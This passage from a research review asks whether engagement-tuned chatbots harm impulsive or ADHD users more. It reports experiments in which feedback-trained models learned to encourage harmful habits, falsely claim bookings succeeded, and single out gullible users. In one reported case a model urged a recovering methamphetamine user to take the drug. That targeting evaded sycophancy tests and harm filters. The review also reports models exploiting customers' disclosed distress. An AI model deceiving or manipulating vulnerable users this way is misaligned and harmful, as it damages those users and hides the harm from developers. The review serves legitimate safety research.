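| Trained on judgements in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

A developer with only the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference, and would have picked the version that people regretted using.

However, these shoppers gave high ratings because the chatbot had misled them, and a perfectly patient person would have made the same mistake. Present bias can also make ratings miss later harm, because a user may like a reply despite knowing that another hour of chatting will hurt them tomorrow. This would make steep discounters' ratings worse guides to their interests than other people's. Liang and colleagues did not measure discounting, so their experiment supports the claim that ratings can miss later harm, but not that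 this problem is worse for steep discounters.

Ratings of real conversations also suggest that a rating can reflect harm the user has already felt, but not harm still to come. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 500,000 conversations that users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had rated, and flagged those in which Claude might distort the user's beliefs or take over personal judgements and decisions. Flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But the share was well below average when users had already acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and instantly regretting it. It was above average when users had adopted false beliefs, probably because they had not noticed. The data cover only people who chose to leave a rating, and do not show how they would have rated a different reply.

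Training does not have to reproduce all of this bias. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They designed prompts to provoke the flagged behaviour, then used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. This made the behaviour neither much more nor much less common, whereas we would expect a clear preference for it based on raw thumbs-up data.

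### An illustrative example of unequal harm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one more turn of chat gives pleasure worth 3 now and causes harm worth 5 tomorrow. A present-biased user multiplies tomorrow's harm by β, and so continues if 3 is greater than β × 5. Someone with a β of 0.5 counts the harm as 2.5 and continues, losing 2 per turn as they will later judge it. Someone with a β of 0.8 counts it as 4 and stops. If tuning raises the pleasure to 4.5, both continue and both lose 0.5 per turn.

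| Pleasure per turn | User with β = 0.5 | User with β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stops | Stops |
| 3 | Continues, loses 2 | Stops |
| 4.5 | Continues, loses 0.5 | Continues, loses 0.5 |
| 5.5 | Continues, gains 0.5 | Continues, gains 0.5 |

Tuning that raises the pleasure from 2 to 3 harms only the more present-biased user. Raising it from 3 to 4.5 harms only the other user, who now keeps chatting instead of stopping, while the more present-biased user loses less per turn than before. A person with a β of 0.5 chats at a loss whenever the pleasure is between 2.5 and 5, while a person with a β of 0.8 does so only between 4 and 5. More present-biased people are therefore vulnerable to a wider range of designs, but in theory a particular design will not necessarily harm them more. The example also leaves out how many turns each person takes and assumes that the cost is the same for both, though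 it may differ if one of them is already behind with their work.

The effect also depends on people being impatient over hours, which money questionnaires do not measure. The earlier money example compared discount rates of 0.1 and 0.01 per day. Under the hyperbolic formula, people with those rates would count a harm of 5 tomorrow as about 4.5 and 4.95 today, so they would nearly always make the same decision about another turn. The theory matters in practice only if steep discounters are much more impatient about tonight and tomorrow than their choices about money over several weeks suggest.

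### Usefulness, quitting and subscriptions

One objection is that an assistant can also bring forward the rewards of useful work. Suppose starting a report takes effort worth 4 today and brings a benefit worth 6 tomorrow. A person with a β of 0.5 values the benefit at 3 and puts the report off, while a person with a β of 0.8 values it at 4.8 and starts. If an assistant cuts the effort to 2.5, both start, and each comes out 3.5 ahead. The more present-biased person would have gained nothing without the assistant, while the other would have gained 2. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) formally studies the same idea, looking for distractions to remove or shortcuts to add so that a present-biased person finishes a series of tasks.

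The theory that predicts greater harm to steep discounters thus also predicts greater benefits for them. Whether tuning encourages the harm or the benefit depends on the signal being optimized. An assistant that gets the report done in four messages scores lower on conversation length than one that takes twenty, but it may score higher on return visits.

People who expect to overuse a chatbot may avoid it, which would hurt the company. In Ichihashi and Kim's model in *Addictive Platforms* (2022), a more addictive service is less attractive to join but holds more of people's attention once they have joined, so a company that makes its service too addictive loses users. The model assumes that people foresee the problem, but Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that social media users were only partly aware of their own self-control problems. People can also open the app on impulse, and quitting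 means giving up the assistant's help as well as the late-night chats.

Competition does not reliably solve this problem. Ichihashi and Kim show that when people have no more attention to give, making a service more addictive only takes time from its rivals. Extra competition can then leave users worse off, though it helps them when attention is less scarce. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) models an app that switches to extremely addictive content, which lengthens sessions but drives users away. A competitor may respond by showing fewer advertisements, which could benefit the competitor's users.

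How a company earns money also affects how addictive it makes its service. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, companies that charge a price unrelated to attention don't make their services addictive, because they gain nothing from holding people longer. But users can sometimes be better off with services that earn money from attention. Those services are harder to give up once people have joined, so a new one has to offer more to be worth adding.

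OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that advertising in ChatGPT had reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after its launch, adding to revenue from subscriptions, business products and usage-based charges to developers. That is less than a dollar a year per weekly user, so the incentive from advertising is still small per person. It is likely to grow, since OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a new visual format and better ways to measure advertisements' results.

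Subscriptions weaken the incentive to prolong sessions but don't remove it. Anderson and colleagues point out that retention targets reward continued use even when users would be better off with less. A different revenue model wouldn't solve the measurement problem either. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a company with no interest in profit still harms its users because it mistakes time spent for satisfaction.

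### Predictions that could test the theory

Heavier use by steep discounters would not confirm the theory, because they might find assistants more useful. A better test would measure people's discounting first and then randomly give them a tuned or an untuned chatbot. The theory predicts that tuning adds more unwanted time for steep discounters than for patient users. The experiment should include several strengths of tuning, since strong tuning may add unwanted time for patient users too.

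Researchers could separate overuse from usefulness by asking people the next day whether each session was worthwhile. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that beyond a certain length, longer sessions go with higher welfare if span exceeds moreishness, and lower welfare if the reverse is true. If the theory is right, steep discounters' next-day judgements should start to worsen at shorter session lengths than other people's. If assistants mainly help them, their longest sessions should instead be among those they value most.

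Comparing immediate ratings with next-day ratings would help distinguish present bias from being misled. If present bias is the cause, ratings should drop more among steep discounters, even when they knew about the later downsides beforehand. If the chatbot misled people, telling them about the downsides in advance should remove most of the drop.

People with ADHD may also chat for a long time because they lose track of time or find it hard to stop. A visible clock should help those who lose track of time but do little for those who know how late it is and stay anyway. Delaying each reply by a few seconds should discourage steep discounters most, though it might also help people who find it hard to stop. Chai Research tested a one-second delay but did not measure users' discounting.

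Companies could look for warning signs in data they already have. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer sessions combined with fewer people opening the app are a sign of high moreishness. Chai's reward models do not fit that pattern, because retention rose along with conversation length. But those results are averages, and a minority of users could have chatted much longer and then quit.

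## Can a model learn to single out susceptible users?

The unequal effects predicted so far come from a chatbot that treats all users alike, and targeting would add to them. A model that encouraged bad habits only in users who reward encouragement would behave well in most conversations, so a company looking at averages could miss the harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on user feedback can produce such a model without anyone intending it.

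### Training on simulated feedback

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose developer had already trained it to avoid harmful replies. They then put it through repeated rounds of training:

1. The model talked with simulated users, usually 160 per setting in each round.
2. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
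4. Training made the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely.

They continued until the ratings stopped rising, and did this in four settings.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A wish to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | A request for a ticket or table, which the booking tool fails to process | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
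| Action advice | Doubts about trying something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| Political questions | A strong opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

At first, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that they could give positive feedback to harmful replies. The original model had almost always behaved well, except in some action-advice conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy conversations covered 12 problems, including impulsive decisions, overspending and neglected responsibilities.

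The team then made most of the therapy users non-gameable. The model received a short profile of each user, presented as its notes from earlier sessions. These profiles implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat everyone else properly.

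In two conversations with a version of the model trained with 10 percent gameable users, a man three days off methamphetamine asked whether to take a small dose to get through his shifts. The model told him he needed the drug when his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but praised his three days off it and offered to help him find alternatives when his profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

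A simple calculation shows why the profile matters so much. Suppose a harmful reply gains g rating points with a gameable user and loses l points with anyone else. If a share p of users is gameable and the model cannot tell them apart, harmful replies raise the average rating only if:

p × g > (1 − p) × l

If 2 percent of users reward a harmful reply, giving it to everyone raises the average reward only if the gain from each of those users is more than 49 times the loss from each other user. With a reliable cue that identifies those users, the model can give the harmful reply only to them.

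A model can also learn to target users from a cue that doesn't describe a weakness. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target gameable users even faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. In another version, users had no profiles and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users, but also in 20 percent of those with non-gameable users, because its targeting was imprecise.

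### Why tests and safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models with two standard sycophancy tests and one toxicity test. The sycophancy tests check, for example, whether a model changes a correct quiz answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. When 2 percent of the users were gameable, the scores matched the original model's. The test questions did not include the user profiles that triggered the harmful behaviour, so the tests could miss it.

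One of the two safeguards the team tried was mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when these examples made up to 75 percent of the data. But it improved the models' test scores, which could falsely reassure a developer.

The other was to have a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. The researchers tried several versions, such as giving it written principles or having it grade harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. In therapy talk, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour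 from the borderline ones that remained.

### What the experiment leaves open

All the users were simulated. The researchers note that repeatedly deploying such models with real people would be costly and could be unethical. They also wrote the simulated users' preferences themselves, so the experiment shows that training can exploit a difference in feedback once it exists, but not how common that difference is among real users. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, but the 2 percent result comes only from therapy conversations with the smaller Llama model.

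The cue was gullibility or overdependence, neither of which is the same as impulsivity. Someone who steeply discounts future rewards may still know that a chatbot is flattering them. Williams and colleagues list short-sightedness among the reasons people give bad feedback, which links their work to discounting, but they did not give any simulated user a discount rate.

### Later experiments with more models

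Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, studied a trait closer to impulsivity. They defined gameable users as people whose feedback follows short-sighted preferences with harmful long-term consequences, and made half of their simulated users gameable. They trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three of the four settings and measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than others.

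Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy talk, but more in action advice and political questions. The rank correlation between model size and exploitation was −0.84 in therapy talk, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, +0.81 in action advice, and +0.72 in political questions.

To explain the reversal, the researchers changed the action-advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Casting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to break the link between model size and exploitation. The results closely resembled those from therapy talk only after the researchers also stated users' vulnerability in the profile and removed differences in writing style. They conclude that larger models respond more carefully to an explicit warning, but are also better at noticing and exploiting subtle signs, such as a message that asks for validation. Chatbots get an explicit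 warning about few impulsive users, so the action-advice result is probably more relevant to them.

Some models, however, earned high ratings from gameable users with safe replies. In both advice settings, replies that asked the user questions tended to earn higher ratings, and such questions need not be harmful. The results come from simulated users, and the largest model was far smaller than today's leading assistants.

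Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer commercial models in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They gave 15 models the role of a company's customer assistant, with a hidden instruction to promote an option the model would not otherwise recommend. An airline assistant, for example, had to promote a $150 voucher over a $420 refund. Each customer either disclosed a vulnerability, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or stated the opposite. The researchers measured how much more the hidden goal increased exploitation of the disclosed vulnerability than of the opposite statement.

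Twelve of the 15 models used distress or financial strain to promote the hidden goal. The extra exploitation averaged 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for financial strain among the nine open models, compared with 19.4 and 21.6 in Gemini-3.6-Flash. But GPT-6.1-sol pursued the hidden goal in at most 2.1 percent of replies, so developers can prevent this behaviour.

This targeting came from a business's instructions, and Jiang and colleagues did not test whether feedback training would cause it. The models did not exploit every weakness. They targeted customers who lacked knowledge less often than knowledgeable ones, and whether a customer had anyone to ask made no difference. It is therefore hard to predict how the models would treat a customer who admits to buying on impulse, which the researchers did not test.

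### Can a system recognise the trait?

Researchers have tried to infer discounting from online behaviour for years. Ding, Bickel and Pan (2017), in *$1 Today or $2 Tomorrow?*, compared the Facebook likes and discount rates of 6,330 people, using data from 2007 to 2012. The single like most strongly associated with steep discounting was for the rapper Lil Wayne, with a correlation of 0.077, which accounts for about 0.6 percent of the variation in discounting between people. Combining all of a person's likes predicted discounting better, and the best methods performed more than twice as well as a model that used the raw likes. The researchers say they aimed to understand behaviour, not to build a perfect predictor.

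Phones also record possible signs of ADHD. *Identifying Digital Markers of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD) in a Remote Monitoring Setting* (Sankesara, Denyer and colleagues, 2025) followed 20 people with ADHD and 20 without for ten weeks. The groups differed significantly on five of ten measures. People with ADHD took longer to respond to notifications from social apps, and the light around them varied more while they used their phones (a difference of 0.86 standard deviations between the groups). Total phone time did not differ significantly, although a sample of 40 could easily miss a moderate difference. The team did not try to predict who had ADHD.

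Text classifiers appear more accurate. *Larger models yield better results?* reports 85 to 87 percent accuracy in classifying Reddit posts about ADHD-related concerns, but the labels describe posts, not people with a clinical diagnosis. In the general population, a classifier this accurate would still mostly flag people without ADHD, because at a prevalence of 2.5 percent only about 25 in 1,000 adults have it.

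| Signal | Assumed accuracy in both groups | People with ADHD flagged, of 25 | People without ADHD flagged, of 975 | Share of flagged people who have ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in light during phone use | 67% | 17 | 325 | 5% |
| Text | 87% | 22 | 127 | 15% |

The first row assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. The second assumes that accuracy on posts carries over to people, which is optimistic.

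Research samples can hide this problem. *Exploring the Behavior of Users With Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder on Twitter* compared 3,135 users who had posted that they had ADHD with 3,223 controls. In a sample split this evenly, about 87 percent of the people flagged by the same hypothetical text classifier would have ADHD, compared with 15 percent in the general population.

These signals would be too inaccurate for diagnosis, but a model could still learn to exploit them. If, for simplicity, everyone with ADHD is gameable and nobody else is, then without any signal, training would favor a harmful reply only if it gained 39 times as much from a gameable user as it lost with anyone else. Among people flagged by the text classifier, the required ratio would fall to about 6. This targeting would be crude, reaching about six people without ADHD for each person with it.

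A model may not need to infer that users have ADHD, because they can mention it when they ask for help with planning. It could also learn from how a user has responded before. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes using a simulator that predicts users' engagement and comments to guide training. The simulator's predictions improved as its developers extended each user's engagement history from 10 items to 150. A company can use a prediction of what will keep someone engaged even if nobody knows why it works.

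### Memory as a route to targeting

Memory lets an assistant carry such information from one conversation to the next. In one version of Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model had no user profile and the users' messages contained few clues. It struggled to distinguish gameable users after one message but had no trouble after two. An assistant that remembers months of conversations has far more information to use.

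Memory also seems to make models more agreeable in general. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) used artificial conversations in which a user held a false belief. Across three memory systems and five models, memory caused more sycophancy than the plain chat history did. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found that models agreed more with users when they had stored profiles of them, except for Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it was poor at building profiles.

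Neither result shows targeting, which would require the model to flatter some users more than others based on stored information about them. But the necessary conditions do occur together in real products. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed both the model's memory and the use of thumbs-up ratings.

### Exploitation without a label

Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023) argue in *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* that a system can exploit a vulnerability that nobody has named. They were writing about recommender systems, which choose posts, songs or products for each user. If depressed people engage more with sad posts, a system that maximises engagement will show them more, and this may deepen their depression. The same process would be harmless if it showed more taco recipes to someone who likes them. They also list low impulse control as a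 vulnerability, in the context of in-game purchases.

The paper argues from examples and does not test the mechanism. The favourite-colour experiment provides some evidence for it in chatbots, since nobody told the model that users who liked red were gameable. But the argument also requires susceptible people to reward replies that harm them. Williams and colleagues built this into their simulation, but for steep discounters it remains an assumption until someone compares their ratings and return visits with other people's.

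The risk also depends on how a company collects feedback. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who judge its replies, so it cannot adapt to their weaknesses. A user's thumbs-up, by contrast, is linked to that user's conversation and perhaps to a stored profile. An A/B test can favour a version that already targets people, though it cannot create targeting by itself. If one version doubles use among 2 percent of users and has no effect on the rest, average use rises by 2 percent, assuming everyone started at the same level. The company would see the increase without knowing that it came entirely from a small group.

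There is little evidence from real products. For social media, Strümke and colleagues cite press reports of a leaked Facebook document about deliberately detecting moods, such as feeling "worthless" or "insecure", in users as young as 14. For chatbots, Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. But without a comparison of how those chatbots treated other users, these cases cannot show that the chatbots singled out vulnerable users.

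None of these studies shows a deployed assistant targeting users with ADHD, and none of the three targeting experiments used ADHD or impulsivity as a cue. Researchers could test for such targeting by adapting Jiang and colleagues' matched messages. One simulated user would mention having ADHD and struggling to stop chatting, another would say that stopping is easy, and both would then say they were going to bed. If the assistant tried harder to keep the first user talking, that would be evidence of targeting, whereas giving that user shorter instructions or offering to set a timer would be ordinary personalisation. Outsiders could run the test without the company's cooperation because it requires only access to the chat.

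## Do people with ADHD or steep discounting use digital media more compulsively?

Researchers have studied social media, games and smartphones for much longer than chatbots, often in people with ADHD. None of these studies involved a chatbot, but their results bear on the third and fourth links in the chain, that steep discounters respond more strongly to products designed to keep them engaged and that they suffer more harm. Most of the studies measured problematic use (often called addiction), meaning use that a person struggles to control and that causes harm.

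### What the pooled studies found

People with more ADHD symptoms report more problematic use. *The association between attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder and internet addiction* pooled 15 studies and found a moderate link, although 13 of them measured both at a single point in time. For gaming, *ADHD and gaming addiction in adolescents* describes a meta-analysis that also found a moderate link, with large differences between studies. In the paper's own data, children with an ADHD diagnosis scored about 19 percent higher on a gaming addiction questionnaire, a smaller gap than in much of the earlier work. According to *Co-occurrence of Adult ADHD Symptoms and Problematic Internet Use and Its Links* (El Archi, Barrault and colleagues, 2022), problematic internet use also tends to be more severe and harder to treat when it occurs with ADHD.

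The evidence on discounting is more uneven. Weinsztok and colleagues pooled studies that either compared discounting in people with and without a behavioural addiction or correlated discounting with the severity of the behaviour. The table shows their results for digital media alongside a result from *The Relationship Between Self-Control and Internet Addiction Among Students*, which pooled studies of impulsivity in general.

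| What the studies compared | Number of results | Pooled effect | 95% interval | Heterogeneity (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting in people with gaming disorder and controls | 13 | d = 0.89 | 0.53 to 1.24 | 82% |
| Discounting in problematic internet or smartphone users and controls | 6 | d = 0.16 | −0.05 to 0.37 | 53% |
| Discounting and severity of problematic internet or smartphone use | 10 | r = 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.20 | 82% |
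| Impulsivity and internet addiction in students | 46 | r = 0.37 | 0.31 to 0.43 | 98% |

I² is the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Here it is 82 percent, so the average combines results that disagree a lot.

The gaming result is large, but it falls to 0.68 when one study is removed. It also comes from comparing people at the extremes. Two studies that looked across the whole range of gamers found correlations of only 0.03 and 0.12. For the internet and smartphones, the gap between groups is too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation of 0.13 means discounting accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in problematic use. When Weinsztok and colleagues adjusted for studies that probably went unpublished, that correlation fell to 0.08.

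Impulsivity in general is much more strongly linked to problematic use than discounting is. This is consistent with *Impulsivity is the principal correlate of problematic internet use in young adults*, a study of 214 patients at a Milan clinic for adult ADHD. Of these patients, 62 percent scored as problematic internet users and another 15 percent as highly problematic. The study had no comparison group, and people who reach a specialist clinic may have more difficulties than others with ADHD.

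The contrast may arise because acting without forethought matters more for internet use than how someone values a later reward. It may also come from the method, since a person who says "I act on impulse" on one questionnaire is likely to admit to losing control on the next, whereas a discounting task involves only choices between sums of money. The pooled figure is also not stable across age groups. *The Association Between Internet Addiction and Adolescents' Mental Health* reported a correlation with impulsiveness of 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.61 to 0.87, which is compatible with a strong correlation in either direction.

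Money may also be the wrong reward to test. Weinsztok and colleagues found only one study that used a different reward, and its video game players discounted game time more steeply than money. Infrequent players did this too, so the result does not show that heavy players differ from others in this respect.

### More use, or more trouble with the same use?

Problematic use and heavy use don't always go together. In *Internet Habits, Problematic Internet Use, and Online Risk Practices Among Adolescents*, Isorna, Liñares and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,359 students in Spain aged 12 to 18, of whom 256 reported an ADHD diagnosis. Of the students with ADHD, 25.8 percent scored as problematic users, compared with 18 percent of the others. But a slightly smaller share of the students with ADHD spent more than three hours a day online (44.5 percent, compared with 47.3 percent).

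The gap was widest among girls. Problematic use affected 34.5 percent of girls with ADHD and 21 percent of other girls. Girls with ADHD were also more likely to go online after midnight at least once a week (68 versus 52 percent). Boys with and without ADHD did not differ significantly in any of the habits surveyed. Across the whole survey, about 92 percent of problematic users had no ADHD diagnosis.

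If students with ADHD spend no more time online than other students but report more trouble from it, the same amount of use may be doing them more harm. But their answers may also reflect the ADHD itself. A student whose schoolwork suffers for other reasons, but who blames the phone, will score higher on a scale that asks whether the internet interferes with schoolwork.

Danielsen, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *The association between ADHD symptoms and different dimensions of problematic use*, tried to avoid some faults of addiction checklists. They surveyed 3,568 high school students in Bergen, Norway, using questions developed from group interviews with adolescents. The questions formed three scales: subjective overuse (the feeling of using social media too much), social obligations (pressure to be present and fear of missing out), and source of concern (feeling worried or overwhelmed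 by one's own use). The researchers divided the students into quarters by ADHD symptoms, separately for boys and girls. The next table shows how far the top quarter scored above the bottom quarter, in standard deviations, before and after adjusting for depressive symptoms and the family's economic position.

| Scale | Boys, unadjusted | Boys, adjusted | Girls, unadjusted | Girls, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
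| Subjective overuse | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Social obligations | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Source of concern | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

Depression accounts for roughly a third of the gap in social obligations and concern, but for little of the gap in overuse. Scores also rose with each quartile of ADHD symptoms, so students with moderate symptoms reported more trouble than those with few. Still, ADHD symptoms, depression and economic position together explained only 9 percent of the variation in overuse among boys and 5 percent among girls.

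The new scales also overlap with ADHD. One overuse question is whether social media "takes away focus from more important things", and losing focus on important things is a symptom of ADHD. Another is whether parents think the student spends too long on social media, and Danielsen and colleagues suggest that adolescents with ADHD symptoms may have more conflicts with their parents. The team also warns that adolescents with ADHD tend to see themselves more negatively, which could raise their scores on both questionnaires even if the two problems were unrelated.

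Behavioural measures avoid that bias, but they often show no link. *On the relationship between internet addiction and ADHD symptoms in adults* found a correlation of 0.53 between a questionnaire on internet addiction and one on ADHD symptoms. Participants also took a Stroop test, in which they named the colour of a word's letters while ignoring the colour the word spelled. Their difficulty with this test correlated at only 0.01 with internet addiction. But it also correlated at only 0.05 with the ADHD questionnaire, so the test may not measure the kind of inattention that people notice in daily life.

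Records of actual use are better evidence, but they are scarce and do not all agree. *Understanding Problematic Social Media Use in Adolescents with Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a review, describes an analysis of 1.3 million posts by more than a thousand Twitter users who said they had ADHD. They posted more than matched users, and more often at night. The small phone-tracking study by Sankesara and colleagues found no significant difference in total phone time. Posting more also does not prove a loss of control, and usage logs cannot show whether a person wanted to stop.

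### Which comes first?

A correlation between ADHD symptoms and problematic use may arise because the symptoms make people more susceptible, because the use worsens the symptoms, or because something else causes both. The third link in the chain depends on the first of these explanations being true.

In July 2026, Jason Nagata and colleagues published a study in *JAMA Network Open* that followed 11,286 American adolescents over five years, according to Psychiatric News' *Problematic Social Media Use Associated With ADHD*. The adolescents rated their own problematic social media use, and their parents rated their ADHD symptoms. Between the ages of 14 and 16, when an adolescent's problematic use rose, the parents reported more symptoms a year later. More symptoms also preceded more problematic use, but only between 14 and 15.

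HealthDay's *Problematic social media use linked to worsening of ADHD symptoms* (2026) reports small effects, with a coefficient of 0.08 for both one-year intervals. On a standardised scale, an increase of one standard deviation in problematic use would precede an increase of 0.08 standard deviations in symptoms. HealthDay also notes that one of the researchers had served as an expert witness in social media lawsuits.

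Nagata's team compared each adolescent with that adolescent's own usual level, so genes, upbringing and other stable factors cannot explain the result. But this method also removes lasting differences between adolescents, which matter most here. If a girl has had ADHD since early childhood and it makes her more susceptible to social media every year, her problematic use will be high throughout, and an analysis of year-to-year changes will count that as her normal level. The weaker path from symptoms to use is therefore poor evidence against a lasting susceptibility.

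Another reason for doubt is that changes in problematic use predicted parents' ratings of ADHD symptoms but not the adolescents' own ratings. This is surprising, because correlations are usually stronger when the same person answers for both measures. Parents may notice inattention that their children overlook, or parents who are tired of arguing about the phone may rate their child as more inattentive.

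Results also differed by sex. epocrates' *Compulsive social media use may worsen ADHD symptoms* (2026) reports that problematic use predicted later symptoms in boys at two assessments in a row but did not significantly predict them in girls. According to Psychiatric News, the researchers urged caution about this difference because problematic use and ADHD symptoms were also correlated in girls. In the Spanish survey, the gap in problematic use between students with and without ADHD was larger among girls.

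Other longitudinal studies of young people also suggest that social media use can precede ADHD symptoms. Boer, Stevens and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder‐Symptoms, Social Media Use Intensity, and Social Media Use*, surveyed 543 Dutch adolescents three times. They found that problematic use preceded an increase in ADHD symptoms, but intensity of use did not, and they found no effect in the other direction. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) describes a study by Nivins and colleagues, who concluded that social media use caused a small increase in inattentive symptoms. If these findings hold, ADHD and problematic use are correlated partly because the products harm attention, including in people who had no particular weakness to begin with. That would strengthen the case against the products but weaken the claim that they affect people with ADHD most.

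Depression can be both a cause and a result of compulsive digital media use. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, reports on a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents, in which compulsive social media use and depressive symptoms reinforced each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls. The study found no such cycle for anxiety. For gaming, *Problematic online gaming mediates the association between attention-deficit/hyperactivity and subsequent mental health* identifies problematic use as a mediator between ADHD symptoms and later mental health problems. Danielsen and colleagues adjusted for depression, which removes a misleading part of the correlation if depression comes first, but may remove part of the real effect if problematic use causes the depression.

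Lost sleep could work in a similar way. Danielsen and colleagues suggest that adolescents who feel obliged to reply to friends stay up late, and that the lack of sleep makes them less attentive and more impulsive. A tired student without ADHD could therefore score high on both questionnaires. The team did not adjust for sleep, so its results cannot show how often this happens.

There is little evidence on short videos, although they deliver something new every few seconds and so might be expected to show the clearest effect on impatient users. In *Association between short-form video media use and inattentive, hyperactive-impulsive, and oppositional defiant*, Aroonkamonsri (2026) asked the caregivers of 214 Thai children aged 3 to 5 about viewing and behaviour. The children watched short videos for an average of 1.6 hours a day, and those who watched more had more symptoms of inattention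 and, to a lesser degree, of hyperactivity. Some of the children came from a child psychiatry clinic, and caregivers may give restless children a phone to calm them, so the symptoms may lead to the viewing.

### Does discounting explain the link?

Even if ADHD comes first, it need not lead to problematic use through discounting. Todorovic and colleagues tested this directly by looking for mediation. A mediator is an intermediate step that carries an effect from one thing to another. For discounting to be a mediator here, two things must hold. People with more ADHD symptoms must discount more steeply (step a), and people who discount more steeply must have more problematic use than others with the same level of ADHD symptoms (step b). Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, a × b, which is the part of the link that runs through discounting. The parts add up:

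total effect = direct effect + the sum of the indirect effects

The team recruited 111 young adults with an average age of 21 and tested one mediator for each part of the triple-pathway model of ADHD: discounting, inhibition and timing. Participants completed a questionnaire and a computer task for each mediator. The discounting task offered 100 euros after delays of six hours to five years. Participants had to cancel key presses in the inhibition task and compare the lengths of two sounds in the timing task.

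ADHD symptoms went with problematic social media use (a total effect of 0.38) and with problematic gaming (0.36). But none of the three mediators was significant for either, whether the researchers measured it by questionnaire or by task. These are the questionnaire results for social media:

| Possible mediator | Step a | Step b | Indirect effect (a × b) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.32 | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
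| Inhibition | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.04 to 0.42 |
| Timing | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.17 |

These and the direct effect of 0.15 add up to the total effect of 0.38. All three intervals include zero, so each indirect effect could be due to chance.

Discounting did not link ADHD symptoms to problematic social media use. People with more ADHD symptoms described themselves as more inclined to choose immediate rewards, but people with this inclination reported hardly more problematic social media use than others (a correlation of 0.06). In the computer task, discounting was almost unrelated to either ADHD symptoms or problematic social media use.

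This study provides the most direct evidence on the proposed mechanism, and its results count against that mechanism, but it was too small to settle the question. The researchers calculated that they needed 90 people to detect medium-sized effects, and they had usable data from 109 for social media and 87 for gaming. If the true correlation between discounting and problematic use is 0.13, as the pooled studies suggest, a study of 109 people would detect it about one time in four. Detecting it four times in five would take about 460 people.

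The sample was also poorly suited to studying gaming. It was 84 percent female, although gaming problems are more common in men, and only 9 percent of participants scored above the cutoff for problematic gaming. With so few problem gamers, a study can easily miss what distinguishes them. The interval for discounting and gaming ran from −0.03 to 0.21, so discounting could still account for more than half of the total effect. The researchers did not recruit people with an ADHD diagnosis, although 41 percent of participants had symptoms above the screening cutoff. Participants answered everything in one half-hour session, so even a significant result would not have shown which came first.

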